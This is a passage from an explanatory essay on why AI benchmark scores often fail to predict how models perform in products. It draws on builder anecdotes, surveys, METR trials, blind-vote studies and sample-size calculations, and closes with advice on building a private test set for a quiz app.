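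Kagi's figures also support Valentine's second explanation, which Byrnes preferred. GPT-4o scored 48.4%, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet ZeroPath had seen its largest gain when it switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o in the meantime. Still, a builder who relied on Kagi's ranking could have picked the worse model for the scanner, even though nobody had leaked the questions.

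Other commenters blamed the harness. One thought that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made a poor agent without specially designed tools and prompts. A developer who worked on the same security problem had, like Valentine, seen large gains from the Claude releases and none from the others. But that developer's team had not yet seriously tuned its prompts for OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or the prompts failed to bring it out. When a team has spent months fitting its prompts to one model, other models start at a disadvantage.

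Saturation could also explain some of the plateau. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored near the maximum on the internal benchmark, later models had little room to improve. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the developers did not find many more bugs either, and Valentine said the scanner still fell short of a human professional.

An employee who ran evaluations at OpenAI objected to the word "bullshit" and suggested "narrow" instead. The employee said the evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly defined programming was overwhelming, but conceded a good deal to Valentine by admitting that public evidence for broader tasks was weaker. The Google DeepMind employee also conceded a good deal to Valentine, writing that benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did, although tests of agents probably still had some value.

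Someone at a market research firm had a different experience from Valentine's. They wrote that about six months after a one-hour training session on free tools, the firm's staff were automating about half their work, for $50 per person per month. Both reports could be accurate, because summarising public information is much easier for a model than breaking into software.

Valentine also softened the essay soon after publishing it. The first version credited only Claude 3.6 with a minor improvement. He added "an even smaller bump with 3.7" and explained that his wording had exaggerated the team's difficulties with newer models.

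### How the result changed

Someone later asked Valentine whether his experience had changed since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The reply was "Completely different", followed by a remark that the flaws "we're finding" with OpenAI's latest coding models were "crazy". The reply was almost certainly Valentine's, since the question was about his experience and the reply uses "we" for the company.

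His original observation may still have been correct. A later report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is consistent with it. According to LWN's *Firefox*, version 150 of the browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla wrote that computers had been completely incapable of such work a few months before. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic had already described Claude Opus 4.6 as notably better than its predecessors at finding serious flaws. Mozilla's report carries more weight because Anthropic sells the model, while Mozilla's engineers had to examine the bugs and fix them.

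The change undermines Valentine's conclusion. He had seen one product plateau for about seven months and inferred that the reported progress was not general. But a product can stay flat while the underlying ability improves, because a scan succeeds only if many steps go right. Suppose a scan takes 20 steps and their errors are independent. Raising the success rate per step from 70% to 80% lifts the chance of a complete success only from 0.1% to 1%, which a builder would hardly notice. Raising it from 90% to 99% lifts that chance from 12% to 82%. This would produce a long plateau and then a sudden jump, but nobody has shown that it happened at ZeroPath, where better prompts may also have contributed.

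Willison (2026) described a similar jump in coding, writing on 4 January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder problems became solvable.

A quiz question needs far fewer steps than a security scan, so a quiz app should improve more smoothly as the model's factual accuracy improves. Its builder would be less likely to see this kind of plateau and would have less reason to dismiss a gain on a factual benchmark.

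Rankings based on real work can mislead, as benchmarks can, so some success stories from security need more caution than Mozilla's. The startup XBOW announced that its automated tester had reached the top of a ranking on HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws to companies. A critic in the LessWrong discussion objected that the ranking was based on votes rather than money earned, and that XBOW had mostly submitted bugs to unpaid programmes, where it had few competitors.

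### Months of work or a benchmark of one's own

Willison had been less sure of Opus 4.5 at first. With early access, he used it over a weekend for a large revision of one of his programs, and it did most of the work across 39 files. His access ended before he had finished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that production coding was a less effective way to judge a new model than he had expected. About six weeks later, he called Opus 4.5 part of a turning point.

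Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, thinks such delays are normal. His main example is GPT-5, which disappointed most people at launch. Three months later he preferred its coding version to every other model for agentic programming, because it solved more of his hard problems.

Goedecke, a software engineer, distrusts published scores for two reasons. Real programming problems depend on so much context that they are hard to turn into tests, and SWE-bench, for example, covers only Python. He is also fairly confident that no large company releases a model until it can point to some tests on which the model beats its rivals. If he is right, good scores in a launch announcement carry almost no information, because every announcement has them. A result from an outside tester who chose the questions beforehand would still be informative.

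Quick personal trials do not satisfy Goedecke either. Strong models sometimes fail trick questions for no clear reason. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. That test worked when the drawings were bad, but it is hard to say whether a drawing with correctly placed feet is better than one with spokes on the wheel. Goedecke instead trusts tests in which he gives the model a task he is also working on himself. These take time, and he learns little unless he understands the problem well enough to judge the answer.

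He also argues that people may think language models have stalled once the models surpass them. He would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s, so if he judged only by his own games, he would think chess programs had stopped improving then. The argument is weaker for trivia, because people can often look up answers they could never have given themselves. It applies better to judging whether a question is well written or subtly ambiguous, which even the public health experts in Harris and colleagues' study often disagreed about.

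To avoid repeating months of work for every release, Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, recommends saving the tasks that a leading model fails and writing an automatic test for each. Running these tests on a new model costs a few dollars, he writes in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, and they also show whether a change to a prompt helped. He modelled the idea on a collection by Nicholas Carlini, who had turned his own conversations with models into nearly 100 tests.

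Yang once asked a model to write a program that converts a recording of a computer terminal into plain text. The program started new frames at the wrong points. Explaining the rule explicitly fixed the problem, but he thought a model should not need the explanation, so he left it out when he added the task to his collection. For longer projects, he suggests saving the state of the code, or the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong.

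Collecting only failures creates two problems. The old model will look worse than it is, because some of its failures were bad luck. Suppose it solves each of 50 tasks 60% of the time, and Yang saved each task when it failed. A new model that was only equally good would solve about 30 of them, which could look like great progress. Rerunning the old model alongside the new one would correct for this. The collection also contains nothing that the old model got right on the first attempt, so Yang could not use it to detect that a new model has become worse at those tasks.

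A quiz builder can adapt the method by saving questions that players have reported, along with a random sample of questions that a person has found correct. The builder can use these to test a validator or the model's factual knowledge, but would still have to check new questions to test how well a model writes them.

Yang hopes that people will publish their collections of tests so that laboratories can see what users need. But models could then be trained on those tests, so a builder who wants to keep a reliable private measure should hold some back.

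### Why product teams cannot act on their results

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who built products on language models. The interviewees worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, at companies ranging from tiny startups to very large firms. Most used models from outside suppliers. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

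Twelve of the 19 builders described starting with informal trials, or "vibe checks". One scored a writing assistant's characters out of ten in a spreadsheet but still called the result "based on vibes". Seventeen collected feedback from users and 15 consulted experts. Several used leaderboards to shortlist models, but none reported running a general benchmark such as MMLU to evaluate their product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

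That is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it sounds. Developers usually publish a model's MMLU score, so a product team would gain little by measuring it again. And the teams that used leaderboards to make a shortlist were trusting them to rule out bad models.

The interviews give more reason to doubt that an app reveals a model's quality. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning their results into improvements. One team scored how well its product's answers matched the source documents, but nobody could say what they would do if the score were 0.5. A tester told another team that its chatbot sounded patronising, but the team still didn't know whether to change the prompt, the length of the replies or something else. Like outside auditors, these teams often could not tell whether the model was at fault.

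User feedback can also contradict the engineers' judgment. A researcher on voice systems for cars recalled sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted even though the engineers called it a bug. In legal research, a thumbs-down could not show which of many possible errors had occurred.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement is a necessary response to unpredictable models and that researchers should help teams make it more systematic. Their argument is persuasive for qualities such as tone. Someone building a quiz app needs informal judgement less, because they can check most answer keys against a source.

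Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, traced some errors to the model and others to the harness by running the same models in different commercial agent products, on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex, so the harness alone made a difference of about 11 points. When asked about a legal AI company's latest funding round, Opus gave figures from an earlier round in both Claude Code and Cursor, without any warning, so Lu and colleagues attributed the error to the model. They attributed GPT-5.2's failure on another research task to the harness, because the model scored zero in Claude Code but 0.4 in Codex, which prompted it to search more persistently.

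### The same answers, judged by different users

A model can also disappoint a user whose needs differ from what a benchmark measures. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they try out models. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, and 86% said they had at some point found that a model felt significantly different from what its scores suggested.

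The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the respondents used AI every day, and someone who has tried dozens of models need only have been surprised once to answer yes. The survey also recruited through social media, and 94% of respondents were AI specialists or had other technical backgrounds. Their views on what benchmarks miss are more useful. They named qualities such as fit with their own work, clarity, stability and the handling of ambiguous requests. When they judged answers themselves, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their work.

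The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. They found that people personalise both the tasks they set and the standards they use to judge the answers. To see how much this matters, they invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and compared pairs of models on 100 short programming problems. If only one program worked, it won. Otherwise, language models judged which answer would suit the user better. The researchers then repeated the comparison with prompts rewritten to fit each user, and with neutral rewordings as a control.

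These are GPT-5.1's win rates against two other models:

| Opponent | Imagined user | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The column for the original prompts is the most revealing because those prompts contain no information about the user. The judges preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-4o 9% of the time when judging on behalf of a beginner and 88% of the time on behalf of an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations like a tutor's. Two people could therefore accurately report opposite experiences of the same models.

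The reversals under personalised prompts are less certain. GPT-5.1 helped write those prompts and was one of the judges of its own answers, although the pattern was mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the prompts. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements. On the original prompts, they agreed with the judges 89% of the time, but that sample was chosen partly because the judges agreed with each other. On the personalised prompts, agreement was low and the check was inconclusive.

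Fewer such differences arise in a quiz app, because the right answer to a factual question is the same for a beginner and an expert. The builder's choice of model may still depend on whether players want long explanations, hard questions or jokes.

### Cost, delay and obedience

Surveys of teams show which problems a benchmark score leaves out. In December 2025 and January 2026, Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI companies connected with a startup accelerator and asked which technical problems they faced:

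| Problem | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Unstable or inconsistent output | 59% |
| Failure to follow instructions in complex situations | 52% |
| Hallucination or factual errors | 41% |
| Slow operation or high cost | 41% |
| Trouble with long documents or memory | 33% |

Builders often reported hallucination, but it tied for third with speed and cost. An accuracy score averages out instability and usually doesn't include price. It may also fail to reflect a model's tendency to ignore instructions such as "report only flaws that attackers can reach" or "return exactly five questions".

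The model with the best score can be too expensive to use. GPT-4.5 scored 69%, the highest of the models Byrnes listed from Kagi's test, but Valentine's team had not tried it because they could not have afforded to use it in the product. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were less worried about price because their agents saved doctors and senior engineers time. A free quiz app has no such savings to offset its costs.

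Tolerance for delay varies just as much. Two thirds of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 teams they interviewed needed answers in real time. For teams building voice assistants, delay was the main difficulty. A quiz app with a player waiting is closer to these real-time applications, so a model that reasons for two minutes might be the most accurate and still be the wrong choice.

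Few companies could measure whether a change had helped. Only three of the 27 in Lu and colleagues' survey had a structured set of tests that ran automatically, and seven had no explicit criteria. After updating a model or changing a prompt, 26% were highly confident that the new version was better, 63% had low confidence and 7% had none. The question covered both kinds of change, although *AlphaEval* elsewhere presents the 63% as doubt about model updates alone. In most of these companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

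These samples lean towards people with opinions about evaluation. Just over half of the companies that Lu and colleagues invited took part, and all of them came from one accelerator's network. The researchers were also promoting a method for building tests, which gave them a reason to stress the need for one. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. None of the surveys counted how often a benchmark had correctly predicted which model would work better in a product. Builders whose experience matched the scores also have little reason to write essays about it.

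Founders also have a commercial interest in crediting their own engineering when a product improves, because competitors cannot copy that engineering just by switching to the same model. Valentine acknowledged this interest, writing that slow progress was good news for someone selling a product around models that could not yet do the whole job. He had also been nervous about publishing because customers might have blamed his team for the plateau. His later report of a dramatic improvement is more convincing because he had publicly argued that progress had stalled.

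## Controlled tests of users' judgement and of benchmarks' predictive value

Valentine and most of the other builders judged models by how well their own work seemed to go. Controlled studies can compare such impressions with measurements. In the best-known one, experienced programmers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from large projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI tools. When allowed AI, most used a code editor with Claude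 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19% longer (margin of error 2% to 39%) on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI, so they were not poor judges of their work in general. But nobody did the same task both ways, so they had nothing to compare their AI-assisted work with. With AI, they also spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some found this less tiring and may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier.

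The trial is good evidence about self-assessment but weak evidence about current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster, but both margins of error included zero. METR considers these results unreliable because some programmers refused to take part, no longer wanting to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. This probably removed many of the cases in which AI helps most, so the true gain may be larger.

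Self-reports remain hard to trust even if the tools now help. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

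Comparing two models is different from comparing AI with no AI, and a quiz builder can look up whether an answer is right. The trial therefore gives reason to distrust a feeling that a new model is better, but not to distrust a count of the model's wrong answers.

### What sways a blind vote

Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but voters still see how each answer looks. Compar:IA, a French government website, works much like Chatbot Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes on 116 models. The study estimated how an answer's odds of winning changed when it had more of a given feature than its rival, controlling for which models wrote the answers and for the other measured features.

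An increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. The same increase in length went with 8% higher odds, and in vocabulary variety with 17%. These effects are small in any single vote. For example, 11% higher odds raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. But they can add up in a ranking where many models are close together. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 models moved at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places.

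The adjusted ranking may not be better. Bold text can help readers find the answer, and a longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length and formatting may also remove real differences in quality. The researchers compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

The effect of length also varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which preferred and rejected answers were almost the same length, averaging 956 and 940 characters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were consistently longer, and that answers which did well in the comparisons tended to do worse on safety.

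*compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French site, adds tone and reply speed to the cues that may influence voters. None of these studies measured flattery directly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that politeness and positive sentiment had little influence by themselves, but an answer can flatter a user without being polite, for example by agreeing with a false belief.

Someone comparing two quiz models can avoid most of these problems by showing graders only the question, the options and the marked answer, all in the same plain layout. If graders also see the model's explanation, they may accept a wrong answer because the explanation is persuasive.

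### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a builder checks 30 answers from each of two models and finds three wrong answers from model A and one from model B. This is almost no evidence that B is better. By Fisher's exact test, if the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 61% of the time. Four errors divided at random between two sets of 30 answers split two and two 39% of the time, and every other split is at least as uneven as three and one.

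The number of questions needed per model depends on the two true error rates, p₁ and p₂:

questions per model ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the builder an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of seeing one when none exists. The formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Error rates to tell apart | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 70 |
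| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 9% and 6% | 1,200 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 |

A modest number of questions can reveal that one model is much worse than another, but measuring small differences between good models takes much longer. At two minutes per question, the pace in Harris and colleagues' study, checking two models on 1,200 questions each would take 80 hours.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose model A has a 9% error rate, model B has a 6% error rate, and both are wrong on 4% of the questions. Then A alone is wrong on 5% and B alone on 2%, and about 600 questions are enough to detect the difference. This works well for testing factual knowledge, but less well for testing quiz writing, because each model writes different questions. Even if the builder gives them the same topics, their errors will match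 less closely.

Practitioners often recommend far fewer cases. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) advises developers to start with five to ten typical tasks, and Haldar writes in *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* that even tens of examples get a team "pretty far". Ten tasks are too few to rank models. If one model succeeds on nine of ten and the other on five, Fisher's test gives a 14% probability that two equally good models would differ at least that much by chance.

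Ten tasks are much better for finding common faults. If a model ignores an instruction 30% of the time, a builder who tries ten independent cases has a 97% chance of seeing this at least once. So a small test can be enough to reject a model, even when it cannot show which of two acceptable models is better.

### Prompts and harnesses that hide a better model

A large sample does not remove the disadvantage that a new model faces when the builder has tuned the prompt to the old one. Here are invented error rates for a quiz app:

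| | Old prompt | Prompt tuned to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 10% |
| New model | 9% | 5% |

A builder who changes only the model sees the error rate rise from 8% to 9% and keeps the old model. But when each model has the prompt that suits it best, the error rate is 5% for the new model and 8% for the old one. The builder should also spend about the same effort on both prompts, because otherwise the new model may do better only because someone has just worked on its prompt.

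The harness can matter as much as the prompt. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeating the same test changed a score by 1 to 3 points and using a different harness changed it by more than 5. Lu and colleagues found that one model's score differed by about 11 points between two commercial products.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) mentions two cases that would have been hard for a user to notice. In one, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had a quality problem from 16 to 20 April 2026, in the week after Claude Opus 4.7 came out, so anyone who tried the new model in those days was partly judging a faulty tool. In the other, Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, but one in five of Fable 5's runs had switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal,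 so the test was partly comparing Opus with itself.

A good harness can also make up for a weaker model. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a programmer who spent a day on bug reports from Anthropic's Mythos model, many of them worthless. Luu used a model that seemed moderately less capable, but added a process to reject false reports, and found a steady stream of bugs with no known false alarms. This is one person's account, and the two models were not working on the same code under the same conditions. But it fits the evidence that checking each answer can reduce errors without changing the model.

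Running the old and new models on the same day, with the rest of the app unchanged, avoids some of these problems. If the new model does worse, the builder can adjust its prompt and try again before rejecting it.

### How well scores predict other scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that had all been run on the same models. The researchers could use a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on others, with a typical error of about 4 points.

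So benchmarks mostly agree about which models are strong. An error of 4 points is small when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it can reverse the order of two models that are 3 points apart. Many of the scores also come from the models' developers. Agreement among benchmarks does not show that they predict anything beyond other benchmarks, because developers could train their models for many similar tests at once.

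*TRUEBench* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use, since it tests models as workplace assistants. Across 24 or 31 models, depending on the comparison, its rankings correlated at more than 0.9 with two difficult knowledge tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and at 0.74 with Chatbot Arena. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.9 means that whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 86% of the time, compared with about 77% for a correlation of 0.74.

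These figures cover models of very different strength, while builders usually choose among a few of the best. Correlations shrink when the models are more alike:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all the models, r′ is the correlation within a smaller group, and u is the spread of scores in the smaller group divided by the spread among all the models. If r is 0.9 and the leading models' scores have a quarter of the full spread, r′ is 0.46. The higher-scoring of two leading models would then do better on the other test only about 65% of the time. A benchmark that works well for shortlisting models can therefore be a poor way to choose among the leading ones.

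Benchmarks closer to the actual use may predict users' judgement better. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares test scores with people's votes on answers in Basque. Basque benchmarks had correlations above 0.80 with the votes, and the correlation was particularly strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English, including a trivia test. English benchmarks showed a positive but statistically insignificant correlation, and Spanish ones showed none on average. A builder whose players use another language should look for a test in that language before relying on an English ranking.

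*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) presents computer-generated benchmarks intended to match specific occupations. Their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with scores for the same occupations on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks. They usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though not all of the results were statistically significant.

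Microsoft's article therefore overstates its case when it says that a benchmark score "carries no information" about a use the benchmark did not test. But GDPval and *TRUEBench* are also benchmarks, and none of these correlations shows how a product would perform with its users.

### Whether higher scores lead to better work

A benchmark can overstate how useful a model is even if it ranks models correctly. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them who or what had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human-written fixes. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their code after feedback, which human developers normally do.

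In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI had given six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. A top score on the index therefore does not guarantee adequate work, but this result does not show that the index ranked the models wrongly.

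Hua tested whether a difference in benchmark scores leads to a difference in results. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, compared with Fable's 80.0%. Hua followed 297 Fable users before, during and after the ban, and compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

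Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged, or accepted, within seven days. Fable users' merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than during the ban, with a margin of error from −1.4 to 4.3 points. Hua also studied 1,208 programmers around five other model upgrades and found a change of −0.9 points, with a margin from −1.9 to 0.2. The number of merged pull requests per week did not clearly rise either.

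The ban is unusually good evidence in one respect, because users did not choose when to lose the model. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because the programmers were mostly approving their own work. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, they had merged 95% themselves.

Before Fable came out, its future users already had about 93% of their pull requests merged, so the rate could rise by only about 7 points. A gain of 4.3 points, which Hua's result does not rule out, would have cut the share of unmerged pull requests by more than half. The results from the five upgrades limit any undetected gain in the merge rate to a much smaller size, but users chose when to upgrade. One of the five was the upgrade to Opus 4.7, which was released just before the problem with Claude Code.

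The same two models differed widely on harder work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found that Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The two models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro, although most of these projects are not programming.

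METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus reached in eight. The pilot used only one task, and its models were further apart than Hua's.

These results are compatible if Fable's advantage appears mainly on work that the older model cannot do well. Hua likewise suggests that programmers were giving both models tasks the older one could already do. In a quiz app, if a cheap model already gets 99% of questions about famous films right, players will hardly notice a better one. A gain on a factual benchmark is more likely to matter on obscure topics, where models still make many mistakes.

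### Building a private test set

A builder can use public benchmarks to choose two or three candidate models and then compare them on a private test made from the app's own records. This requires logging each faulty question along with its topic, difficulty, prompt, model version and settings. The test also needs a random sample of ordinary requests, because a collection made up only of failures, like Yang's, is biased.

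A quiz app's test should include factual questions with checked answers and topics on which each model has to write new questions. The mix of topics should match what players choose, or the builder should report results for popular and obscure topics separately.

Graders need written criteria, such as "exactly one option is correct" and "the question is about the requested topic", before they see any results. Haldar warns that when a team's leaders go through human judgements together, they disagree with the graders and with one another. If two people grade some of the same questions, the team can see how often graders disagree and which criteria are unclear.

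The grading should be blind, so the builder removes the models' names, puts all the questions in one format and shuffles them. It also helps to mix in questions that people wrote and checked. METR similarly included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had once accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of them, so a model with a 34% approval rate was doing half as well as people. If quiz graders reject 5% of the human-checked questions, some of the errors they report in the models' questions are probably false alarms too.

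Each model should answer every question several times, but repeated runs add less information than new questions because a model that gets a fact wrong once will often get it wrong again. If repeated results on the same question have a correlation of 0.6, asking 100 questions five times each measures the error rate about as precisely as asking 147 different questions once.

Builders can overfit to their own tests just as laboratories can overfit to public ones. Suppose a builder tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true error rate of 9%. If the results vary independently, the best-scoring prompt will make about four errors on average. It will seem to have cut the error rate by more than half, although it is no better than the others.

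To guard against this, the builder should set aside part of the test, perhaps a third, before tuning anything, and use the rest to adjust prompts, validators and confidence thresholds. The builder then runs only the final candidate and the current version on the reserved part, and accepts the result even if it is disappointing. If the builder instead changes the prompt and runs the reserved questions again, those questions become part of the tuning set, and the builder needs new ones from the app's recent records for the next decision.
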